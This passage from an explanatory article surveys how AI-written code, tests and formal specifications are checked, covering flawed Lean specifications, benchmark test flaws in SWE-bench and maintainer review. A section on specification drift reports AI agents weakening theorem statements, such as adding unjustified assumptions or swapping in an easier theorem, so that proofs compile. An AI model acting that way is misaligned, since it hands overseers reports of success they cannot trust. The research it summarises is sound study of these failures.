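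The agents still proved many programs correct against flawed specifications. Claude wrote a program and a valid proof for 104 of the 161 problems, but 34 of those proofs were for flawed specifications. GPT-5.4 had 33 such proofs out of 105, and Kimi had 24 out of 77. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, and the agents were more likely to complete a proof when the flaw made the specification weaker. Of the 78 problems with no known flaws, Claude solved 70 and GPT-5.4 solved 72.

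The quality of the agents' own specifications is harder to judge. Over three rounds with different prompts, Claude wrote a specification it judged to be a valid reading of the description for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to CLEVER's. Most of the difference came from errors in CLEVER's reference specifications, but 13 problems had a sound reference that none of Claude's specifications matched. The descriptions of those problems allowed more than one reading, often because they didn't specify what to do with unusual inputs. When readings differed in the first round, Claude's specification was usually stronger than the reference, while GPT-5.4's was usually weaker.

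Sosso and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking Claude for every reasonable reading. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, but only 15 of them, covering 11 problems, matched the reference. A single reference is therefore a poor measure of whether a specification is reasonable. But the figure of 159 is less certain than the figure of 80, because it depends on the agent's judgement. The researchers inspected Claude's work for errors, but CLEVER's creators confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark.

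Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. If no program can meet either specification, Lean accepts a proof that they are equivalent, because both are met by the same set of programs, the empty set. Claude produced two such proofs. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each specification, which would rule out such cases.

Newer benchmarks such as *VerusEval* (2026) and *Spec-Harness* (2026) assess AI-written specifications on more than whether a verifier accepts them.

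### Proving sample cases

People can also check a specification without a reference. One method, by Nik Swamy and Lahiri, uses small proof-oriented tests. The tester picks an input and its correct output, then asks a verifier to prove from the specification alone that the function returns this output. In the duplicates example, the verifier can't prove from conditions 1 and 2 that (1, 2, 3, 2, 4) gives (1, 3, 4), because they also allow (4, 3, 1). Adding condition 3 lets the verifier complete the proof.

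In Dafny, Verus and F*, automatic solvers can usually prove within milliseconds that a specification is precise enough for a given test input. Lean has a richer logic, and solvers can handle less of it, as Yueyang Feng explains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), a post on Ilya Sergey's blog. A budget that covers dozens of these tests in Dafny covers three or four in Lean. If a proof fails, the specification may be too weak, or the solver may have missed a proof. A successful proof shows only that the specification is precise enough for that input, and the tester still has to know the right output.

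### Altering outputs and programs

Feng's less demanding alternative is to search for counterexamples instead of proofs. For each sample input, the software checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the right output. It then checks whether the postcondition also accepts other outputs. Random outputs rarely reveal anything, so the software makes small changes to the right one, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an item into a list.

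This approach flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER as too weak, though people had written or reviewed all of them. One VERINA task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there. If the list is empty and the number is 0, the specification accepts 0 as well as −1, because Lean returns 0 when it looks up a position that doesn't exist, and 0 is the number being searched for. The specification also accepts −2, because it never limits the answer to −1 or a real position.

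One CLEVER task is to write a number in binary with "db" at each end. For 0, the specification accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db". The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0" from the character's code. The code of "/" is one lower than that of "0", so the result should be −1, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0.

These tests can't prove that a specification is right, and they missed some flawed ones in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed specifications there. Only 57 specifications went untested, so the 104 tested must include at least 23 of the flawed ones. The tests flagged 18, so they missed at least five. They also give false alarms when a task has several right outputs, such as when a program may sort e-mails from the same sender in either order. And they can't detect a specification that merely restates one algorithm.

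Another option is to alter the program instead of its output and run the verifier again. If the altered program is wrong but still passes, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the weakness in IronFleet's specification this way. This method can reveal errors that only appear over many steps, but it requires a working program and a new verification run for every change. If verification fails, the specification may rule out the error, or the old proof may just not fit the new code. Some alterations don't change the program's behaviour, so a pass isn't always evidence of a weak specification.

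*SpecRL* (2026) describes a way to train a model to write Dafny specifications by rewarding it when they reject outputs that have been altered to be wrong. This removes the incentive to write a specification so weak that any program passes. The choice of wrong outputs also matters, because the model gets no reward for ruling out a mistake that the tests don't include.

### Asking the user

Testing cannot determine which reading of "remove duplicates" the user had in mind. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", so he wants to make each question to the user as informative as possible.

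TiCoder, a system he helped develop, has an AI model write several versions of a program and looks for an input for which they return different results. It then shows the user a proposed result for that input and asks whether it is right. For the duplicates request, the input (1, 3, 4) would not help because both readings return it unchanged. The two readings return different results for (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), so one question about that input is enough to show which the user meant. TiCoder discards the versions that conflict with the answer, and users can keep the tests they approve and use them to check later versions of the program.

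In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged the correctness of AI-written code accurately 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also has to generate enough different programs to find a useful question, which takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. If every program reflects the same misunderstanding, there will be no difference in behavior to ask about. Users who don't know the answer to a question can reply "undefined".

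### Specification drift

A specification can be right at first and become wrong later. Specification drift is the growing difference between a specification or test suite and what users now need or the code now does. It can start with a change to the requirements, the code or the specification itself.

Suppose the user who wanted every repeated number deleted later decides to keep one copy of each. If nobody updates the specification or the code, the old proof still passes, although the program no longer does what the user wants. If a programmer updates only the code, the verifier will reject the new version even though it is correct. An AI agent that receives this error should change the specification to match the new request, but it could instead restore the old behaviour.

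Lahiri lists specifying changes to existing software among the open problems of intent formalization. Most programming consists of such changes, and a request like "add caching" or "fix this bug" describes only what should be different. Everything else the user expects is in the current code, tests and specifications, some of which may be wrong. An AI system has to decide which existing behaviour to preserve, but the methods Lahiri surveys mostly work on self-contained functions written from scratch.

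The code can also change while its documentation stays the same. A verifier can compare a formal specification with the code after every change, which it can't do with ordinary documentation. This works only if the project runs the proofs, and according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's automatic checks did not run them for some modules. The specification must also be strong enough to rule out the new behavior. For example, someone could change the VERINA function to return −2 instead of −1 when a number isn't in the list. The documentation would still give −1 as the result, and other programs that check for −1 would fail. But the function could still pass verification, because the weak specification allows −2.

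### Weakening the statement to finish the proof

The third kind of drift occurs when an AI agent can't prove a statement and changes it to one it can prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents translating proofs about numerical methods into Lean. Without explicit rules against it, Claude added unjustified assumptions to theorems, including inequalities it was supposed to prove. The files compiled, but the theorems no longer matched the original claims.

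The researchers then gave the agents written rules, including the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." The rules helped. In a proof about a method for solving systems of equations, Claude proved 8 of 11 results and stated the other three faithfully, leaving their proofs unfinished for Aristotle to complete later.

The rules didn't always work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was using GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting when it got stuck on a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem and replaced it with the easier one-variable version. After the researchers reminded it of the rule, it restored the original statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Aristotle then proved the original statement in about 12 minutes.

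Some changes altered a theorem without making it easier. In another proof, the source was about matrices of real numbers, but Claude stated the result first for a more abstract kind of object and then for matrices of complex numbers. Mathlib defines some of the necessary tools only for complex numbers, and Claude had followed the library. Getting a statement about real matrices took repeated human corrections. Tekriwal and colleagues concluded that agents were good at finishing proofs once experts had fixed the definitions and assumptions, but unreliable at choosing these themselves. Their case studies show that drift happens with current models, but they don't report how often the agents altered a statement.

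Preventing the agent from editing the specification is a stronger safeguard than a written rule. Bursuc and colleagues did this in their benchmark, because a model could otherwise replace a postcondition with `true` and prove it immediately. Comparator gives mathematicians similar protection by keeping the theorem in a separate trusted file. But if the specification is too strong or contains a mistake, an agent that can't edit it needs a way to report the fault. The agents in the CLEVER audit could do this, and every problem whose reference specification they blamed for a failed proof had a confirmed flaw.

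Sometimes the specification has to change. A proof can help the reviewer by showing that the new version allows every input the old one did and, for those inputs, accepts only outputs the old one accepted. If both hold, the change hasn't weakened the specification. Otherwise, the agent may have weakened it to finish a proof, or the user may have changed their mind. To tell which, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for.

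## Test suites that accept wrong code or reject right code

Benchmarks for AI coding agents usually rely on tests, and the resulting scores can be too high or too low. Weak tests accept some wrong code, and tests that check for things the task didn't ask for reject correct code. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reviewed thousands of AI-written changes to measure how often each error occurs.

### Coverage and mutation score

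A test suite can miss a bug because no test runs the faulty code, or because a test runs it without checking the result. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, so it can reveal only the first problem. Suppose a library charges a fee of 5 for a book that is more than 7 days late:

`def fee(days): return 5 if days > 7 else 0`

The function has one branch that charges the fee and one that doesn't. Calling it with 10 and with 3 runs both, so coverage is 100% even if the tests check only that the function doesn't crash.

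The mutation score shows how much the tests actually check. A tester makes small deliberate changes to the program, one at a time. The mutation score is the share of these altered programs, called mutants, that the tests reject. Here are five mutants of the fee function and three test suites, all with 100% coverage:

| Change to the program | Runs 10 and 3, checks for crashes | Checks that 10 gives 5 and 3 gives 0 | Also checks that 7 gives 0 and 8 gives 5 |
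|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 6 instead of 5 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1 instead of 0 for other books | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `<` instead of `>` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `>=` instead of `>` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Limit of 8 days instead of 7 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Mutation score** | **0%** | **60%** | **100%** |

No test can reject a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. For whole numbers of days, `days >= 8` means the same as `days > 7`, so a tester has to recognize such mutants and leave them out of the score. A bigger limitation is that mutants only alter existing code. If the library's policy also exempted children and the programmer forgot to implement that, there would be no line to cover or alter, and the third suite would still get 100% on both measures.

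The earliest work on mutation testing that *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites is a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. A year later, DeMillo and Lipton co-wrote the attack on program verification that started the dispute over unreadable proofs.

Weak tests became an issue for AI-written code in 2023 with EvalPlus, which expanded the tests of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Yu and colleagues report an 80-fold expansion. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an AI model proposed inputs, software altered them to produce more, and a set of conditions filtered out invalid ones. A reference solution then supplied the right output for each input. The new tests caught wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests had accepted. Generating tests this way is much easier for a self-contained function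 than for a change to a large project, which may depend on a database or other parts of the code.

### How a merged fix becomes a benchmark task

Each of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks comes from a pull request (a proposed code change) that one of 12 open-source Python projects merged. Each pull request resolved an issue describing a bug or missing feature, and included a fix and some tests. The fix is the task's reference patch.

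To set the task, the benchmark's creators put the project back in the state it was in before the fix. An AI agent gets this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes its own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that decide whether the patch counts as a solution:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They should show that the patch resolves the issue.
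- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They should show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A fail-to-pass test only has to fail on the old program and pass on the one with the developer's fix. Such a test may still accept a bad fix or reject a good one that works differently. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, that measures how much harder it is to write tests that also judge other patches correctly. In its most successful setup, AI-written tests distinguished the old program from the fixed one on 59% of tasks. Their results also matched those of the official tests for every other patch in the sample on only 9% of tasks.

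The first complaints about SWE-bench were that its tests were too strict. One task concerns a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, that ignores its `copy` option. The person who filed the issue just points this out and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to give a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

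In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One developer's objection was enough to discard a task, so these rates are probably too high. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

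The reviewers answered a specific question about whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that would accept invalid ones only in a free-text field for other problems. "Verified" therefore means that people screened the tasks mainly for unfairness to the agent.

### Passing patches that are wrong

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request, so a patch can break something that a different file tests and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all written by three AI agents, and 68 of them (7.8%) failed. One of the failing patches, for the web framework Django, was supposed to save session data in an older format, but Django's function for reading that format apparently couldn't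 read the result.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test would catch. It gives an AI model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards any with unreliable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed the projects' full test suites.

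One difference was in SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating the point (1, 2) produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates.

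A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct, since the developer's fix may do things that nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51.

They estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which would make the agents' scores about 6 percentage points too high. If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the projects' own tests although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to 97 of 877. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that passed both checks.

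UTBoost, another project from 2025, used AI to write extra tests for SWE-bench. According to Yu and colleagues, it exposed 345 wrong patches on SWE-bench, but on SWE-bench Verified its tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 passing patches, all from 10 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's developers also found that the program that reads the test logs sometimes misread them. Wu and colleagues report that correcting it changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on SWE-bench Lite, an overlapping selection of tasks. Better tests would not have prevented these errors, because the fault was in how the results were read. The early flight-control audit had a similar problem, since it accepted whatever a Lean file printed.

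Yu and colleagues' own tests rejected far more of the same 11,041 patches, which came from the 30 agents at the top of the leaderboard. GPT-5 first wrote new tests for each task from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then added tests for any lines connected to the fix that the new tests didn't run. In the second stage, an AI model altered the reference patch to produce wrong patches that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each altered patch behaved differently from the reference patch, and GPT-5 wrote tests to reject the ones that did.

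The final tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. GPT-5's first batch of tests caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the remaining lines raised this only to 198, while using the altered patches raised it to 251. Most of the missed errors were evidently in code that some test already ran, as with the fee function.

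In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The original test used the password "secret", so it accepted 25 patches that don't convert the password to a string and fail when the password is a number. The reference patch converts it, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A strict reviewer would call all 25 patches wrong, though they arguably do what the issue asked.

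Cases like this are why I would read the 19.8% as a share of patches that fail stricter tests.

Yu and colleagues go further and call all the rejected patches incorrect. They examined 100 of them by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But they sorted the patches only by type of error, with no category for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

Harder benchmarks have this weakness too. SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks in four programming languages, and the best agent in Yu and colleagues' data solved 45.9% of them. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, their method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

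### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026, eighteen months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

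| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

Tests for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can reject a correct patch. The issue asks for a diagram to show type information. The developer's fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that draws the diagram correctly but has no function with that name fails before the tests can run.

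The second flaw affects a SymPy task about solving equations in modular arithmetic. The developer's pull request fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one. Agents often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious flaws, even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organization, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

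Models can pass some of the unfair tests because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that reasons well from the description but hasn't seen the developer's fix gets no credit on tests like this.

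OpenAI suggested using SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too in July 2026 and withdrew the suggestion. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 broken. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so some may be broken too.

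Most of the flaws were again tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out or misstated what the tests required. But some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Missing checks were the biggest source of disagreement between the engineers and the agents.

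The pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Based on the engineers' main complaints, tests that check too little account for at most about 69 of those. On the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement, or the engineers judged the tasks too harshly.

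Tests added to strengthen a benchmark can have the same flaw. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests requiring behaviour specific to the reference patch. As Wu and colleagues point out, the resulting 10.6% is the share of tasks with a bad test, although Yu and colleagues call it a false-negative rate. The share of correct patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower. Yu and colleagues revised the tests for those 53 tasks before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the patches.

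### Correcting a pass rate

If both error rates were known, correcting a benchmark score would be easy. Let r be the share of patches that pass, e the share of passing patches that are wrong, and f the share of failing patches that are right. Out of N patches, rN pass, and r(1 − e)N of those are right. The other (1 − r)N fail, and (1 − r)fN of those are right. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

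true rate = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)f.

Take an agent that passes 80% of its tasks, and suppose that 11% of its passes are wrong and 4% of its failures are right. Its true rate is 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.712 + 0.008 = 72%. Other values of e and f give quite different answers:

| Wrong passes (e) | True rate if f = 4% | True rate if f = 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 72% | 80% |
| 20% | 65% | 73% |
| 31% | 56% | 64% |

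Two of the values of e are calculated from Wang and colleagues' data, and the other is Yu and colleagues' rejection rate, rounded up. The 4% comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. For that study, project maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. The 44% is the hypothetical value at which the two errors cancel for an agent with an 80% pass rate and 11% wrong passes.

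The errors cancel when re = (1 − r)f, where r is the share of tasks the agent passes, e is the share of those passes that are wrong, and f is the share of its failures that are actually correct. If an agent passes 20% of its tasks and e is 11%, the errors cancel when f is only 2.75%. Tests that are too strict therefore distort low scores more than high ones, while tests that are too weak have the opposite effect.

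A value as high as 44% is possible for a strong agent. A weak agent fails many fair tasks, and most of those failures are real. As agents improve, they solve the fair tasks, so tasks with unfair tests make up a growing share of the remaining failures. OpenAI's 59.4% shows how common flawed tasks can be among the failures, but it isn't an estimate of f, because an agent can also write a bad patch for a flawed task. METR's sample was tiny and wasn't chosen at random, and it provides little evidence about newer agents.

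The value of e also varies between agents. Under Yu and colleagues' tests, the agent previously ranked first lost 21% of its passes, while the one ranked second lost 16% and took the lead. If the new tests are right, applying the same correction to every agent would have left these two in the wrong order.

Even careful readers can't always agree on which patches are wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches from older repair programs, with five judgements for each patch. All five agreed on only 118. Tests don't settle such disagreements, because someone has to decide what result each test should expect. Adding tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass. This lowers e if the newly rejected patches are wrong and raises f if they are right, but the drop in the pass rate doesn't show which has happened.

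### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can fully resolve an issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small test of this, in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

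None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as code that was hard to read. One had passed even though it got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. These estimates were rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects.

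For its 2026 study, METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, the testing tool pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx review 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

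The maintainers accepted only 68% of those reference patches, so some of their objections reflect taste or standards that have changed since. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets 50%. Merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automatic scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. Even with the correction, about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

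METR asked the maintainers for their main reason whenever they rejected a patch. The options were poor code quality (such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions), damage to other code, and failure to resolve the issue. The maintainers used all three, so some of the patches were wrong in the sense of e, which the maintainers had discovered by reading them. But a maintainer who objects to a patch's style isn't claiming that it gives wrong results, so using METR's one half as e in the formula would count patches rejected for style as wrong.

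The comparison with human developers is also uneven, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while developers normally revise a pull request after review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the code quality problems, and doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable patches. However, it favored the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which all four passing patches in the earlier study would have needed.

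How capable a model appears depends heavily on the standard used. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are imprecise because few of the tasks were long, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon. It is much less sure whether the gap is growing. Merge rates seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points a year, too small to distinguish from chance.

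## When one AI system writes the code, the tests and the specification

A maintainer who reviews a patch may notice that its author misunderstood the project. That check is missing when one AI system writes a program, its tests and its specification, and nobody else reads them closely. A single misunderstanding can then enter all three, and they will seem to confirm one another.

### A report of last month's sales

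Suppose a shop manager asks for a function that returns "the total sales for last month" and runs it on 15 March 2026. She means February. An AI system takes the phrase to mean the past 30 days, which began on 13 February, and writes:

- code that adds up all sales from 13 February to 15 March
- a test with a single sale of 40 on 1 March, for which the expected total is 40
- a specification that the total must equal the sum of all sales dated no more than 30 days ago.

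The test passes, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that the code meets the specification. But the manager gets a total that leaves out the first 12 days of February and includes the first half of March.

The specification protects her against slips. If the system had typed 20 instead of 30 in the code, the proof would have failed unless the system had made the same slip in the specification. But it misunderstood "last month" before it wrote anything, so the code, the tests and the specification all contain the same mistake.

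*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. It adds that even a system that understands the request and writes correct code may test only the cases it had in mind. The manager's function might correctly return December's sales when she runs it in January, but if no test covers January, a later change could break that case without anyone noticing.

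### What extra checks are worth

Suppose a program contains an error, and each of k checks misses it with probability p. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is pᵏ. With p = 0.1, three checks all miss the error one time in 1,000.

Now suppose that with probability c, the error has a cause that defeats every check, such as a misreading that the checks share. Otherwise the checks work independently. The chance that all of them miss the error is then

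c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

For p = 0.1, k = 3 and c = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, about 51 times the figure for independent checks. Changing one number at a time shows which improvements matter:

| Checks | Chance that every check misses the error |
|---|---|
| Three checks, p = 0.1, no shared cause | 0.00100 |
| Three checks, p = 0.1, c = 0.05 | 0.05095 |
| Ten checks, p = 0.1, c = 0.05 | 0.05000 |
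| Three checks, p = 0.05, c = 0.05 | 0.05012 |
| Three checks, p = 0.1, c = 0.01 | 0.01099 |

Adding or improving checks of the same kind can't bring the result below c. Lowering c requires a check that doesn't depend on the same reading of the request, such as asking the manager which dates she wants.

Correlation has a similar effect within a test suite. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses an approximation from survey statistics, in which n tests with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. If ρ is 0.1, 100 tests are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more tests can't raise that number above ten.

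Both formulas assume that nobody is looking for a way past the checks. The Collatz "disproof" used a different defect in each of two proof checkers, so it got past both without any shared cause.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Some researchers proposed testing two such programs against each other and treating any answer they shared as correct. Both methods depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

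In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They had to work without discussing the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

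Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if they do. More than one programmer forgot about 180°. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these faults, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They thought some parts of a problem might be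 harder than others, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment used one small task, and students wrote the programs, which ran from 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and that voting might still help, though less than the independence calculation predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

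Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates critical systems need. For example, if three programs each failed once in 10,000 runs and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion runs, which is too rare to confirm by testing.

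### The same task for 48 AI-written programs

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The shared failures came from a few recurring bugs, and the researchers traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

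Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The groups failed 131 times on average, and 11,844 of them never failed. The researchers consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The benefit was uneven across groups, which the average doesn't show. Dividing all the failures among the 5,452 groups that failed at least once gives about 416 failures each, slightly more than for a single program. Wrong answers can win a group's vote only on inputs where at least two of its members fail, and there were just 429 such inputs. So the groups that failed must have failed, on average, on nearly all of them. About two-thirds of the groups were perfect on these inputs, and the rest gained almost nothing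 because they contained two programs with the same mistake. This is what the formula with c predicts. A user who picks three programs at random has good odds of getting a group that is perfect on these inputs, but she can't tell from the programs' agreement whether she has one.

### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

An AI system that writes a test has to decide what result to expect. It can work this out from the request, or it can read the code and record what the code does. If the code is wrong, the second method can produce a test that passes only when the error is present.

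*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) illustrates this with a real bug in a Java library. A text-comparison function should have treated "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a different type of object, but it didn't. An AI model working from the buggy code wrote a test that asserted the wrong behaviour.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the order of coding and testing matters. Five AI models wrote programs for Python tasks, and the researchers kept only wrong programs whose faults were fairly hard to find. The model that wrote each program then wrote tests for the same task. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation,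 where the model saw only the task description, caught 25%.

Tests that models wrote from both the description and the code caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, and only 2 points more than tests written from the code alone. Once the models could see the code, they seem to have largely ignored the description. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to verify its work and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

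Starting a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but the tests still missed three out of four of these faults. If each check has a 75% chance of missing a fault, even three independent checks would all miss it 42% of the time. A new conversation hides the faulty code from the model, but the same model can still misread the request again.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different result from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also flags the faulty result as wrong. The test with a sale on 1 March triggers the fault in the manager's program, because the correct total is 0 and the program returns 40, but it doesn't detect the fault, because it expects 40.

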